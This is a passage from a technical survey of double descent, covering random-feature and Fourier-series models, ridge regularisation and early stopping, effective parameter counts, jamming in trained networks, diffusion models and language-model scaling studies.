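In *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices*, Chen and Schaeffer plotted the test error alongside the feature matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. They drew n = 100 samples with three input coordinates, used a linear target, varied the number of features p up to 500, and averaged ten trials. They tried Fourier features with and without label noise, and ReLU features. In all three cases, the condition number and the test error both peaked at p = n, and the test error was lowest at some p > n.

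The theorem covers Fourier features of Gaussian inputs. When p = n and the dimension is high, the smallest eigenvalue of $Z^{T}Z/p$ is at most about 1/p on average, and the largest is at least about 2 on average. With 1,000 samples and 1,000 features, these bounds are about 0.001 and 2. When p is far from n, all the nonzero eigenvalues are close to 1, provided $Z^{T}Z$ is divided by n instead of p when p < n.

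With 100 samples, the theorem needs about 44,000 features to guarantee, with 98 per cent probability, that the eigenvalues lie between 0.1 and 1.9. It also needs a high input dimension. With three coordinates and the weights used in the plotted simulation, its conditions fail for two or more samples. The simulation therefore supports a broader claim than the theorem, and the proof does not explain the simulated curve.

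Conditioning also predicts test error imperfectly, since linear random features at p = d have a nearly singular feature matrix but a finite test error.

### Choosing frequencies at random

An appendix to the 2018 paper describes a one-dimensional version of the digit experiment, in which the features are waves on a circle with randomly chosen frequencies. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, worked out the error for a discrete form of it. A signal consists of D waves with random coefficients whose squares add up to 1 on average. The analyst observes it at about n of D grid points, chosen at random, and fits about p of the D waves, also chosen at random, setting the other coefficients to zero. Let a = n/D and b = p/D, and let σ² be the total noise over the whole grid. As D grows, the squared error of the coefficients tends to

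$$1-2b+(1+\sigma^2)\frac{b(1-b)}{a-b}\ \ (p<n),\qquad 1-2a+(1+\sigma^2)\frac{a(1-a)}{b-a}\ \ (p>n),$$

and it is infinite at p = n. Belkin, Hsu and Xu had already proved the formula for p > n without noise. The formula for p < n and the noise terms are new. The table gives the error when a quarter of the grid is observed. Setting every coefficient to zero gives an error of 1.

| p/n | No noise | Noise as strong as the signal (σ² = 1) |
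|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 3.06 | 5.50 |
| 1 | diverges | diverges |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 4 (all waves) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Xu and colleagues simulated the model with D = 512 and D = 1,024, averaging over 50 random choices of points and waves, and the peak appeared at p = n. The noise-free simulations matched their finite-size formula almost exactly. There was no dip before the peak, since every wave carried the same share of the signal. When they made the coefficients fall off as 1/j² and added the strongest waves first, the dip returned.

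The paper describes the choice between small and large models as depending on both the noise and the sampling ratio, but its formulas give a simpler rule. If σ² is below 1, the fit with all D waves is better than any fit with p < n, for every sampling ratio. If σ² is above 1, no fit is better than setting every coefficient to zero. The threshold is the same signal-to-noise ratio of 1 that determines whether plain minimum-norm regression has a second minimum.

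### Features from a quantum circuit

A quantum extreme learning machine passes each input through a fixed quantum circuit and uses the average values of several quantities measured at the output as features. Least squares fits the weights that combine them, so the method is random-feature regression with a quantum feature map. Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* that, with correlated features and p < n, the usual error curve and its divergence at p = n still hold if a measure of the correlations grows more slowly than p. For p > n they proved an upper bound on the error that increases with the condition number of the features' covariance.

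They simulated circuits of up to 16 qubits on ordinary computers, with 90 training samples and up to 276 features. The test error peaked at p = 90 features. Each point on the curve averages more than two million test errors, though all the runs for one circuit share the same training inputs. The true labels are a linear function of the features each run selects, so the regression problem changes with p, and Bach's objection to plain regression applies.

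One circuit, which they tuned to produce strongly correlated features, had a second peak away from p = n. When they simulated a finite number of measurements, 1,000 per feature, the second peak disappeared and the one at p = n remained. Each feature is then an average with its own random error, which acts as a ridge penalty, like the noise that replaces the nonlinear part of an activation under Gaussian equivalence. Cutting the number of measurements from 10,000 to 100 lowered the peak and the error beyond it. Their proof guarantees a normal threshold only if the number of measurements grows more slowly than √p. For 276 features, √p is about 17, so this condition seems far stricter than necessary.

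Meyer and colleagues also used three real datasets, on California house prices, diabetes progression, and orders for Apple shares. They found peaks near p = n on all three at every circuit depth they tried.

### Sea temperatures from a few sensors

The third application from 2026 has no random map, but it shows the same boundary when the number of samples varies instead of the number of features. Engineers often describe a large system by a small number of patterns, called modes, and estimate the strength of each mode from a few sensors. The mode strengths are the weights, and each sensor reading is one training sample. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026) applied this method to weekly maps of sea-surface temperature from 1989 to 2023, with 44,219 ocean points per map. It used p = 100 modes and varied the number of sensors,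 n, up to 200.

With well-placed sensors, the error spiked at about 100 sensors, reaching roughly ten times the natural variability of the data, or about 19 °C. With the same number of sensors at random locations, it exceeded a hundred times the variability. Klishin and colleagues traced an earlier spike, at 24 sensors, to a single sensor in a place where the 100 modes hardly vary. Fitting its reading requires enormous mode strengths, just as the two-sample example needed a weight of 20 for its faint feature. Theories that average over random data cannot predict such a spike, because it comes from one particular sensor.

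They derived a formula for the error of any given set of sensors, with no adjustable constants. It reproduced the measured curves, including small jumps, in three seconds, compared with 50 minutes for direct simulation. By switching the causes of the spike on and off, they found that it occurred only with measurement noise or temperature variation outside the 100 modes. With neither, 100 sensors recovered the map exactly. A ridge-type penalty removed the spike in every case.

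Practitioners in this field commonly use as many sensors as modes, which puts them at the peak. Klishin and colleagues note that the peak had already appeared in the documentation of a popular software package for sensor placement, but researchers had not treated it as a phenomenon of its own.

### What limits the height of a measured peak

The experiments agree on where the peak is, but its height depends on choices that have little to do with the model, such as the size of the dataset. For an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries, the smallest singular value is typically about 0.54/√n. Inverting the matrix therefore multiplies the noise variance in the corresponding direction by about 3.4n, which is 340 for 100 samples and 34,000 for 10,000. As a result, the measured peak grows with n.

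The height of the peak also depends on the number of runs. Because the expected error at the threshold is infinite, an average over m runs is typically about m times as large as the error of a single run, so averaging 50 runs gives a much taller peak than plotting one. Fourier series with randomly chosen waves are an exception. There are finitely many ways to choose the points and the waves, so the expected error is finite for any finite D.

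Computer arithmetic sets a third limit. Meyer and colleagues dropped singular values smaller than max(n, p) · ε times the largest, where ε is the rounding unit, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. For 10,000 ReLU features and 10,000 Gaussian samples, the smallest singular value is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ times the largest, well above this cutoff. In single precision the cutoff would be about 10⁻³ times the largest. Roughly a tenth of the directions would then be discarded, and the fit would no longer reproduce every label. Belkin and colleagues added a penalty of 4 × 10⁻⁶ to their ReLU fits on house numbers for numerical stability, which also lowers the peak.

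The choice of error measure matters too. Classification error cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it looks the same whether the squared error at the threshold is ten or ten thousand times its normal value.

Image data also make the region beyond the peak look better than it would on some other data. Handwritten digits have almost no label noise, and a few directions of high variance separate the classes well, both of which favour a low error in very wide models. In the Fourier series model with σ² above 1, no amount of widening helps, and reproducing that case with clean digits requires corrupting the labels. Experiments on digits cannot measure bias and variance directly, because the true function is unknown. *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD* (2021), which confirmed the peak experimentally, evaluates its bounds on bias and variance on MNIST by assuming Gaussian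 label noise of variance 1. A different assumption would change the bias and variance curves but not the position of the peak.

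## What regularisation and early stopping do to the boundary

Among least-squares fits, only the one without a penalty has a test error that diverges at p = n. A ridge penalty adds the same positive amount to every eigenvalue of $Z^{T}Z$, so the fit never divides by a number close to zero. In the proportional limit, the test error with any fixed penalty is a smooth function of p/n, though it can still have a hump whose height depends on the penalty. In plain regression with as many equal-variance inputs as samples, label noise adds about $\sigma^2\big(\frac{1}{2\sqrt\lambda}-\frac12\big)$ to the error when λ is small, which is 4.5σ² at λ = 0.01 and 49.5σ² at λ = 0.0001.

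### The error along one direction

Consider plain regression on p Gaussian inputs of equal variance, and take one singular mode of the input matrix, with strength s. Without a penalty, the fit divides the label noise along this mode by s. With a penalty it multiplies the noise by s/(s² + κ), where κ = nλ is the amount that the penalty adds to the eigenvalue s². It also recovers only a share s²/(s² + κ) of the true coefficient, whose squared size is b² = r²/p on average. The expected squared error along this direction is therefore

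$$\frac{\kappa^2b^2+\sigma^2s^2}{(s^2+\kappa)^2}.$$

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) shows that the test error is the sum of these terms over all p directions, plus σ². The table gives the error along one direction for b² = σ² = 1.

| Eigenvalue s² | κ = 0 | κ = 0.1 | κ = 1 | κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.017 |
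| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a penalty, the error grows without limit as the eigenvalue shrinks towards zero, then drops to 1 when the eigenvalue is exactly zero, because the minimum-norm fit gives that direction no weight. A penalty removes this jump and limits the noise contribution to at most σ²/(4κ), however small the eigenvalue. If the penalty is too large, the error in strong directions increases slightly.

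### Error under the best penalty

The best κ in this formula is σ²/b² for every eigenvalue. The error along a direction is then σ²/(s² + κ), which falls as s² grows. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to prove that adding samples never raises the expected error of the best-penalised fit. A new sample adds a row to the input matrix, which cannot lower any singular value, so no term in the sum rises.

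Without a penalty, the same step can greatly increase the error. When n is just below p, a new sample turns a zero eigenvalue into a tiny positive one, and the error along that direction rises from 1 to 100 in the table's example. The κ = 0.1 column has a smaller jump. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the error also falls steadily with any penalty above the best one. Differentiating the formula shows that half the best value is enough for this.

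The theorem holds for every true weight vector, every noise level and every finite n and p. A companion theorem covers a model close to linear random features that projects d-dimensional Gaussian inputs onto p ≤ d random orthonormal directions. With the best penalty for each p, adding features never raises the expected error. The limiting errors for d = 4n, r² = 10 and σ² = 1 are as follows.

| p/n | No penalty | Best penalty | Best λ |
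|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| 1 | diverges | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| 4 (p = d) | 8.83 | 8.78 | 0.4 |

Predicting zero gives an error of 11, and the fit with the best penalty λ always does better. The best λ shrinks as features are added, because the features miss less of the signal. Nakkiran and colleagues call the best λ constant across model sizes, but their formula for it includes the model size.

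In practice the best penalty is unknown, and choosing one that is too weak can increase the error far more than choosing one that is too strong. In plain regression at p = n with the same signal and noise, the best λ is 0.1 and gives an error of 3.7. A penalty 100 times stronger gives an error of 9.5, still below the error of 11 from predicting zero. A penalty 100 times weaker gives 16.5, and the error grows without bound as the penalty shrinks further. A weak penalty can also remove the peak at n = p while leaving the linear peak at n = d almost unchanged.

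### Where the proof stops

Both theorems assume Gaussian inputs with equal variances and a linear true function. Nakkiran and colleagues found a distribution for which the error under the best penalty rises with more data. The input is (1, 0) with probability 0.98, always with label 1, and (0, 1) with probability 0.02, with label +20 or −20 at random. The best linear predictor equals the true average label for each input, so the linear model is correct, but only the rare input has noisy labels. Because the same penalty applies to a noiseless coordinate and a very noisy one, going from one sample to two raises the error under the best penalty from below 8.157 to above 8.179.

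For Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, they conjecture that the error still falls steadily, and they checked a sufficient condition numerically in many cases. They prove that the error falls steadily under a modified penalty, which measures the weights after rescaling the inputs to equal variance. The rescaling requires only the covariance of the inputs, which can be estimated without labels.

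In an experiment with 30 inputs, 15 of variance 10 and 15 of variance 1, the unpenalised error peaked near n = 15 and n = 30, and the best penalty removed both peaks. The pattern was the same for random ReLU features on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, whether the number of features was fixed at 500 and the dataset grew or the number of samples was fixed at 500 and the number of features grew. For five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 photographs, the test error under the best penalty was "largely monotonic", and no single penalty was best at every width.

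### Stopping early

Gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution only if it runs for long enough. Starting from zero with step size t, the fit has recovered a share

$$1-(1-ts^2)^k$$

of the final least-squares coefficient along a mode of strength s after k steps. For a weak mode this is about kts², and for a strong one it is close to 1. A ridge fit recovers s²/(s² + κ), which is about s²/κ for a weak mode and also close to 1 for a strong one. The two rules therefore agree at both ends when κ = 1/(kt), so stopping after fewer steps resembles a larger penalty.

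With t = 0.01 and k = 100, the matching penalty is κ = 1. At s² = 0.01, gradient descent has recovered 0.995 per cent of the coefficient and ridge 0.990 per cent. At s² = 1, they have recovered 63 and 50 per cent. The error along the s² = 1 direction is 0.54 for gradient descent and 0.50 for ridge, which has the best possible penalty here. After about 10,000 steps, gradient descent has recovered most of the coefficient at s² = 0.01, but it has also fitted the noise, and the error there approaches 100.

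Large models are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few samples. *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD* analyses the simplest version for random features. Each step uses one sample, training stops after one pass through the data, and the final weights are the average of the weights over all the steps. With a constant step size, the variance is at most a constant times p/n for p ≤ n, and at most a constant times (1 + 1/n + n/p) for p > n. The bound is largest near p = n but stays finite there.

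One would expect early stopping to give a finite bound, because the n small steps of a single pass add up to roughly one full gradient step, so the weights barely move from their starting values along directions with tiny eigenvalues. The theorem covers non-Gaussian data and common activations, including ReLU. It gives only an upper bound, so the error itself need not peak.

The paper's main experiment trained a model on 600 images to distinguish the digits 3 and 7, varying the number of random Fourier features across the threshold. The averaged fit had slightly higher error than the minimum-norm solution, and both errors peaked when the number of features equalled the number of samples. However, the runs started near the minimum-norm solution, with Gaussian noise added, and one pass hardly changes the weak directions, so much of the averaged fit's peak could come from the starting point.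 Runs from zero would test the bound more cleanly.

### Counting the parameters again

Another response to the peak is to change the horizontal axis. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that the number of weights stops measuring complexity once p passes n, and that a better measure restores the textbook U-shaped curve.

Their argument starts from the fact that, for p > n, the minimum-norm fit gives the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The first step finds the n directions in feature space that the training samples span, without using the labels. The second fits n coefficients along those directions by ordinary least squares. Adding features changes the directions but leaves the number of coefficients at n.

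In the two-sample example from the start, the strong feature adds a third weight, but the samples still span only two directions, so the model still fits two numbers. In a suitable pair of perpendicular axes, the samples' coordinates are (1, 0) and (1, 1.005), so the second coefficient is 1.99 instead of 20.

Curth and colleagues then define an effective number of parameters. Any least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the effective number is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs of interest. On the training inputs it equals p up to the threshold and n beyond it, but on new inputs it can be very different. In the two-sample example, the effective number at the new point is 1 with one feature, 362 with two and 2.4 with three.

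An experiment on 10,000 MNIST digits with random Fourier features separately varied the number of directions fitted and the number of surplus features, meaning features in excess of the fitted directions. Error followed a U-shaped curve as more of the strongest directions were fitted with the number of surplus features held fixed, but it only fell as features were added to a fixed number of fitted directions. When that fixed number was below n, adding features moved the peak away from p = n or removed it, and a second descent appeared even in models that never fit the labels exactly.

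### An exact test of the new axis

The count at new inputs is n times the variance due to label noise, divided by σ², so the formulas for linear random features give it exactly. The results below are for a Gaussian map with d = 4n, r² = 10 and σ² = 1.

| p/n | Effective count, divided by n | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 19.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 87.5 |
| 1 | diverges | diverges |
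| 2 | 1.33 | 17.3 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 9.8 |
| no limit | 0.33 | 8.8 |

Let v be the middle column. The error is 11 + 8.5v below the threshold and 6 + 8.5v above it, which gives two parallel lines. The peak disappears when the error is plotted against the effective count, because the error rises with the count along each line. This supports Curth and colleagues. But the lines are 5 apart, so models with the same count can have different errors. The gap is bias, which the count leaves out. Curth and colleagues found a similar effect on the digits, where extra features lower the whole curve as well as shifting it to the left.

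The new axis does not remove the singularity either. The effective count diverges at p = n, so the infinite error now lies at the far right end of the plot. Because the count measures variance, it naturally rises and falls with an error that variance dominates. A stronger test is whether it also tracks test error in other models. Curth and colleagues trained boosted trees with many combinations of tree size and learning rate, all to nearly zero training error. Models with lower counts tended to have lower test error, though the paper calls this evidence anecdotal.

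Their paper also notes that early statisticians mostly measured error at the original training inputs, with new noisy labels. Every interpolating model predicts the old labels at those inputs, so its error averages 2σ² whatever p is, and no second descent is possible.

### Is double descent mysterious?

Wilson explains the second descent with another count, the effective dimensionality, $\sum_i \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$. The λᵢ are eigenvalues of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which for least squares is proportional to $Z^{T}Z$, and α is a regularisation constant. In Wilson's plots for an image network and a linear model, the count rises up to interpolation and then falls. Curth and colleagues object that without a penalty it equals min(n, p) in linear regression, so it stays at n throughout the second descent. With a fixed positive α the count still cannot fall, because adding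 a feature cannot lower any eigenvalue of $ZZ^{T}$, whose nonzero eigenvalues are those of $Z^{T}Z$. The fall in the linear plot must depend on some choice beyond the stated formula.

Wilson's broader argument, which depends less on this count, is that a flexible model generalises well if it prefers simple solutions among those that fit. One example is a 15th-order polynomial whose penalty grows with the order of each term. Averaged over 100 fits, it matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial on three problems at every sample size. Older bounds that are tighter for more compressible models can also follow the second descent, since larger models reach a similar training error and compress better. Wilson concedes that double descent deserves further study and that nobody yet knows precisely how size strengthens the preference for simple solutions in neural networks.

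Jeffares and van der Schaar, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, have since questioned how much such explanations are worth. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), they argue that practitioners should not expect double descent in models regularised by a penalty, early stopping or stochastic gradient descent. They warn against explanations made to fit a single curve and show, as a parody, that the number of prime numbers among a network's rounded weights also tracks the test error through double descent. By this standard, the effective count needs more results like the one on boosted trees.

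They do not want researchers to abandon the subject. Double descent led people to re-examine the bias–variance trade-off and the role of memorisation, and they value it as an easy test for general theories. They answer the objection that curiosity is reason enough by saying that most researchers in the field want their work to be useful eventually. Curth and colleagues limit their claim to trees, boosting and linear regression, and describe the exact theories of the peak as complementary to theirs.

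The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the peak means. All sides accept that the unpenalised fit has a peak at p = n, and someone who tunes a penalty may never see it. The habit of using as many sensors as modes is evidence that not everyone tunes one. Klishin and colleagues remove the peak in that case with a ridge penalty that is stronger for modes that usually vary little. They also recommend using fewer sensors than modes, which gave lower error with less computation when combined with the penalty.

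## Comparison with trained neural networks

Every phase boundary so far depends on a feature map that stays fixed while least squares fits the output weights. In an ordinary neural network, gradient descent changes all the layers, so the features depend on the labels. The earlier results still apply if training barely changes the features. When it changes them more, most of the evidence comes from experiments.

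### When the features stay almost fixed

Training is lazy when the slopes of the network's output with respect to its weights hardly change, and the fit is then the regression on gradients described earlier. A large output scale has this effect. For example, a network with one weight w might have output α(w² − 1), where α is a fixed scale. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and the label is 1. The slope is 2αw, so it grows in proportion to w. If α = 1, the weight has to grow to 1.414 and the slope rises by 41 per cent. If α = 100, the weight only has to reach 1.005 and the slope rises by 0.5 per cent. A large number of weights also makes training lazy, because each one needs to move only a little.

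Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, analyze this regression for two-layer networks in which only the first layer trains. Each of N hidden units contributes d features, the inputs multiplied by the slope of the activation at that unit, so p = Nd. They prove that the features can fit any labels once p exceeds n by a factor of a power of log p. In simulations with d = 20 and ReLU activations, the training error fell sharply to zero as p crossed n, without the extra logarithmic factor. The test error was high along the line p = n and fell quickly on either side of it. Their theory of the test error covers only p well above n, so the evidence for this peak comes from the simulations.

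They also show that, however a two-layer network is trained, if its weights stay within reasonable bounds it can fit random labels with a clear margin only when Nd is at least of order n, up to a logarithmic factor. Learning better features therefore cannot lower the threshold much when the labels are random.

For p well above n, both the lazy network and random features predict like polynomial ridge regression with a built-in penalty, but the penalties differ in strength. When n is far below d², the effective model is linear, and the lazy network's penalty is the variance of the activation's slope divided by the square of the slope's mean. The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the penalty is (1/4)/(1/2)² = 1, compared with 1/ζ² = 0.36 for random ReLU features.

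With n = 2d and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 (r² = 10, σ² = 1), the formulas give an error of 3.28 for a very wide lazy network and 2.17 for random features. With r² = σ² = 1, the errors are 1.41 for the lazy network and 1.50 for random features, and 1.41 is the lowest error any penalty can reach. Training the first layer lazily can help or hurt, depending on the signal-to-noise ratio.

Montanari and Zhong also give conditions under which a network trained by gradient descent with very small steps ends up close to this regression. The units start in pairs whose outputs cancel, and the activation must be smooth. If α is large enough, p only has to exceed n by the logarithmic factor. If α is about 1 and n is proportional to d, the guarantee holds only if p is well above n². For 1,000 samples with 1,000 inputs, that means well over a million weights, although a few thousand may be enough to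 fit the labels. Montanari and Zhong suspect that the larger requirement comes from the method of proof. For networks between these two sizes, the theory describes the regression but is not guaranteed to describe the trained network.

### Where trained networks stop fitting

In 2018 and 2019 a group of physicists located the interpolation threshold in networks in which every layer is trained. They compared it with jamming, the point at which grains packed ever more densely can no longer avoid touching. Each training sample is a constraint, like a pair of grains that must not overlap, and the weights are the variables that can be adjusted to satisfy it.

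In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) trained ReLU networks of about 8,000 weights on random points with random labels of +1 or −1. They used a squared hinge loss, which is zero for a sample once the output has the right sign and a sufficient margin. With up to 2.8 samples per weight, the loss fell to zero. Above 2.9, the loss stayed positive, and the fraction of samples that missed the margin jumped to about a quarter. Networks with two, three and five hidden layers behaved alike.

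In least squares, the threshold is one sample per weight because each label imposes an equation. With the hinge loss, each label imposes only an inequality, which is easier to satisfy. Cover proved in 1965 that even a single unit with d weights can separate up to about 2d random points. The ratio of 2.8 therefore reflects both the loss and the training of all the layers, and the experiment does not distinguish their effects.

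The jamming analogy also helps explain why training reaches zero loss. One part of the loss's curvature comes from the slopes of the outputs. It is never negative, and it is positive in at most as many directions as there are unfitted samples. The rest comes from the curvature of the outputs, and in the ReLU experiments it was negative in about half of all directions. At a local minimum, the first part must offset these negative directions. The kinks of ReLU offset some of them too, so a local minimum with nonzero loss needs at least one unfitted sample for every four weights. A network with more than four weights per sample should therefore have no such minimum. Measured spectra support this counting argument, but it is not a proof. The actual threshold was much lower, at about 0.35 weights per sample.

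Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with five hidden layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using ten summary numbers per image and up to 50,000 images. The error on new digits peaked sharply at the threshold, but the peak disappeared when they recorded the lowest error reached at any time during training. Fitting the digits took far fewer weights than fitting random data, and the number of weights needed grew more slowly than the number of images. The rule p = n is therefore specific to least squares on fixed features. In a trained network, the threshold also depends on how regular the labels are.

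Beyond the threshold, the error behaves much as in the random-feature theory. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, averaged the outputs of 20 networks trained on the same 10,000 digits from different random starting weights. The average had a nearly constant error at every size beyond the threshold, so single networks improved slowly with size because their outputs depended less on the starting weights. On their fitted curve, a network with a million weights has an error of 5.9 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent for an infinitely large one. This excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, and therefore to the width of each layer, as is the corresponding term for random features.

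The agreement is weaker at the peak. A scaling argument in the same paper suggests that the size of the network's output grows as one over the distance from the threshold. For random features, the square of the output grows at that rate, so the output diverges more slowly.

### Label noise, training time and data

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the peak in architectures in common use at the time. They trained ResNet18 image networks of varying width for 4,000 passes through the CIFAR photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the test error levelled off near the threshold when the labels were clean and rose to a peak when some, such as 15 per cent, were wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it peaked even with clean labels. The test error also peaked for transformers trained on 160,000 sentences to translate German into English.

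To compare such different models, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity. This is the largest number of samples on which a training procedure still reaches almost zero training error. They hypothesised that the peak occurs where this number equals n. For ridgeless random features with a nonlinear activation, the effective complexity is simply p. For a network it also depends on the labels and on the procedure:

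- Wrong labels are harder to fit, so a larger network is needed to fit them, and the peak moves to larger models.
- Random shifts and flips of the images have the same effect.
- Longer training raises the complexity of a given network, so a large network can pass through the peak as it trains. Its test error falls, rises and falls again.
- More data moves the peak to larger models. Some transformers had a higher test loss with 18,000 sentences than with 4,000.

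The hypothesis relates all of these results to a single quantity, but it is imprecise. Nakkiran and colleagues chose a cutoff of 10 per cent for "almost zero" by rule of thumb, and they have no formula for the width of the region around the threshold. The hypothesis therefore predicts roughly where a peak can occur, but not whether one will occur or how high it will be. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that label noise raises the peak and shifts it to larger models, and concluded that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning.

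In a regression on fixed features, test error can rise while gradient descent fits noise along one direction and fall again later as it fits signal along a weaker one. A rise and second fall in a network's test error during training therefore does not prove that its features are changing.

### Both peaks in trained networks

In their triple descent paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues also tested whether trained networks have separate peaks at n = d and n = p. They used an untrained ReLU network to label Gaussian inputs with d = 196, and added noise of variance 5 to the labels. They then trained tanh networks with three layers of weights on this data for 1,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent.

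The trained networks showed both peaks. As with random features, adding a ridge-type penalty or averaging over ten networks lowered the peak near n = p far more than the one at n = d. Replacing tanh with ReLU weakened the peak at n = d. The peak at n = d formed early in training and the one near n = p formed late, as expected if the late peak comes from very small eigenvalues. The random-feature map therefore describes these networks well for unstructured inputs, although the set-up did not force lazy training.

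The map is less accurate for CIFAR-10 photographs. The error was high over a broad range of n below d, instead of having one peak at n = d. With tanh, two peaks stood out in this range, at about n = d/30 and n = d/100. Uneven input variances can produce such peaks in linear regression too. The other peak, whose position depends on the number of weights p, moved to larger n as training continued. d'Ascoli and colleagues report that its position grows more slowly than p, as $n\sim p^{a}$ with a < 1.

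The paper's explanation for this exponent is inconsistent with it. The paper argues that real images become easier to fit as the dataset grows, because the network has already learned the underlying rule. If so, the number of samples at the peak should grow faster than p, as in Spigler and colleagues' digit experiments. The heavy label noise may matter, since there is no rule to learn in the noise, but the paper does not test that. The exponent is therefore weak evidence about real images in general.

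### What fixed features cannot learn

Lazy networks and random features share a limitation that an ordinary trained network can avoid. Montanari and Zhong simulated a target that depends only on g, the input along a single direction. The target is a sum of a linear, a quadratic and a fourth-degree polynomial in g, with variances 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, plus noise of variance 0.25. With d = 20, the lazy network's test error stayed well above the noise even when n was about d². The staircase described earlier explains why. Fixed features have no preferred direction, so to learn the fourth-degree part of this target, they must learn every fourth-degree polynomial in all d inputs, which takes more than 4 million samples when d = 100.

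A network that finds the direction has only a one-dimensional curve left to fit. A simple way to estimate the direction is to average the input vectors, each multiplied by its label. This average is the true direction times √0.4, plus a random vector whose squared length is about 1.25d/n. For d = 100, the table compares the error of the best curve along this estimated direction with the error of infinitely many random ReLU features, which comes from the formula for uneven variances. Both errors include the noise. Predicting the mean gives an error of 1.25.

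| Samples | Cosine between estimated and true direction | Error with the estimated direction | Error with fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.998 | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The first step of gradient descent on the first layer performs almost exactly this average. If the output starts near zero, the step changes unit j's weights by an amount proportional to

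$$a_j\,\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,\varphi'\!\left(\frac{\theta_j\cdot x_i}{\sqrt d}\right)x_i\;\approx\;a_j\,\mu_1\,\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i ,$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's output weight and μ₁ is the average slope of the activation. Every unit moves along the same vector, by a different amount.

In 2022 Ba and co-workers analysed a single gradient step on the first-layer weights in the proportional limit, with the output layer then refitted by ridge regression. After a small step, Gaussian equivalence still holds, and the features improve on the initial random ones, but the model cannot beat the best linear function of the inputs. If the step size grows with the network's width, the model can beat the best linear function for some targets, and so can do better than random features and a wide range of kernel methods.

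The equivalence breaks because a large step makes the nonlinear remainders of different features correlated. If the step makes the shared vector account for half the variance of each unit's weighted sum, the correlation between two remainders rises from about 0.009 to about 0.22 for ReLU with d = 100. The remainders all contain the same nonlinear function of the shared direction, so they no longer average out like independent noise, and the output layer can use that function. Moniri and co-workers showed in 2023 that steps growing with the sample size add several such shared components to the feature matrix, each for a different polynomial, and that these components determine the limiting errors.

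How much training the first layer helps depends on the target. The average above gives no useful direction if the target has no linear part, as with g² − 1. Damian and co-workers proved in 2022 that about d² samples are enough to learn polynomials that depend on a few directions, under a condition on their quadratic part, whereas fixed kernels need about $d^k$ for degree k. A general quadratic function has no special direction to find, so training the first layer cannot reduce the number of samples below order d².

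The least-squares threshold remains when the features are learned. If training stops after one step and the output layer then fits n new samples without a penalty, the feature matrix has n rows and p columns, and the fit becomes exact at p = n. Better features capture more of the signal, which lowers the error near the peak but does not move the peak.

### A peak in image generators

Researchers have since studied double descent in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Training them is a regression with squared-error loss, in which the network predicts the noise added to each image. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) combines a random-feature calculation with experiments on U-Nets, a standard network for this task. The U-Nets had between 29,000 and 240 million weights and trained for 2 million steps on 512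 to 8,192 small photographs of faces.

Each of the n images appeared with m samples of noise, so there were nm training pairs. In the random-feature model, each output has p weights to match nm values, and the test loss peaks at p of order nm, as simple counting would suggest. But the loss starts to rise much earlier, at p of order n, whatever m is. Past the peak it falls again and levels off above its earlier minimum. The U-Nets showed the same pattern. The calculation uses a modified form of Gaussian equivalence because noisy copies of the same image have correlated remainders.

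In ordinary regression on noisy labels, very wide models can reach a low error because the fit averages out most of the noise. Here the fit also averages out the noise, but it approaches the best noise predictor for the n training images, which reproduces those images. The bias keeps growing after the peak while the variance falls. Urfin and colleagues call this "malign" overfitting. They place real diffusion models on the rising part of the curve before the peak because m is large in practice, about 2,000 for one standard model. A ridge penalty in the theory and early stopping in the U-Nets each removed both the peak and the high plateau, and the largest models then had the lowest loss.

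### Large language models

Scaling studies train models of many sizes on varying amounts of data, so they should show any peak in the range they cover. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that double descent generally does not appear in the main scaling studies of language models, from 2020 and 2022, or in a 2022 study of image transformers, and suggest regularisation as the reason. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the 2019 experiments, also says that the peak appears in training without early stopping or regularisation.

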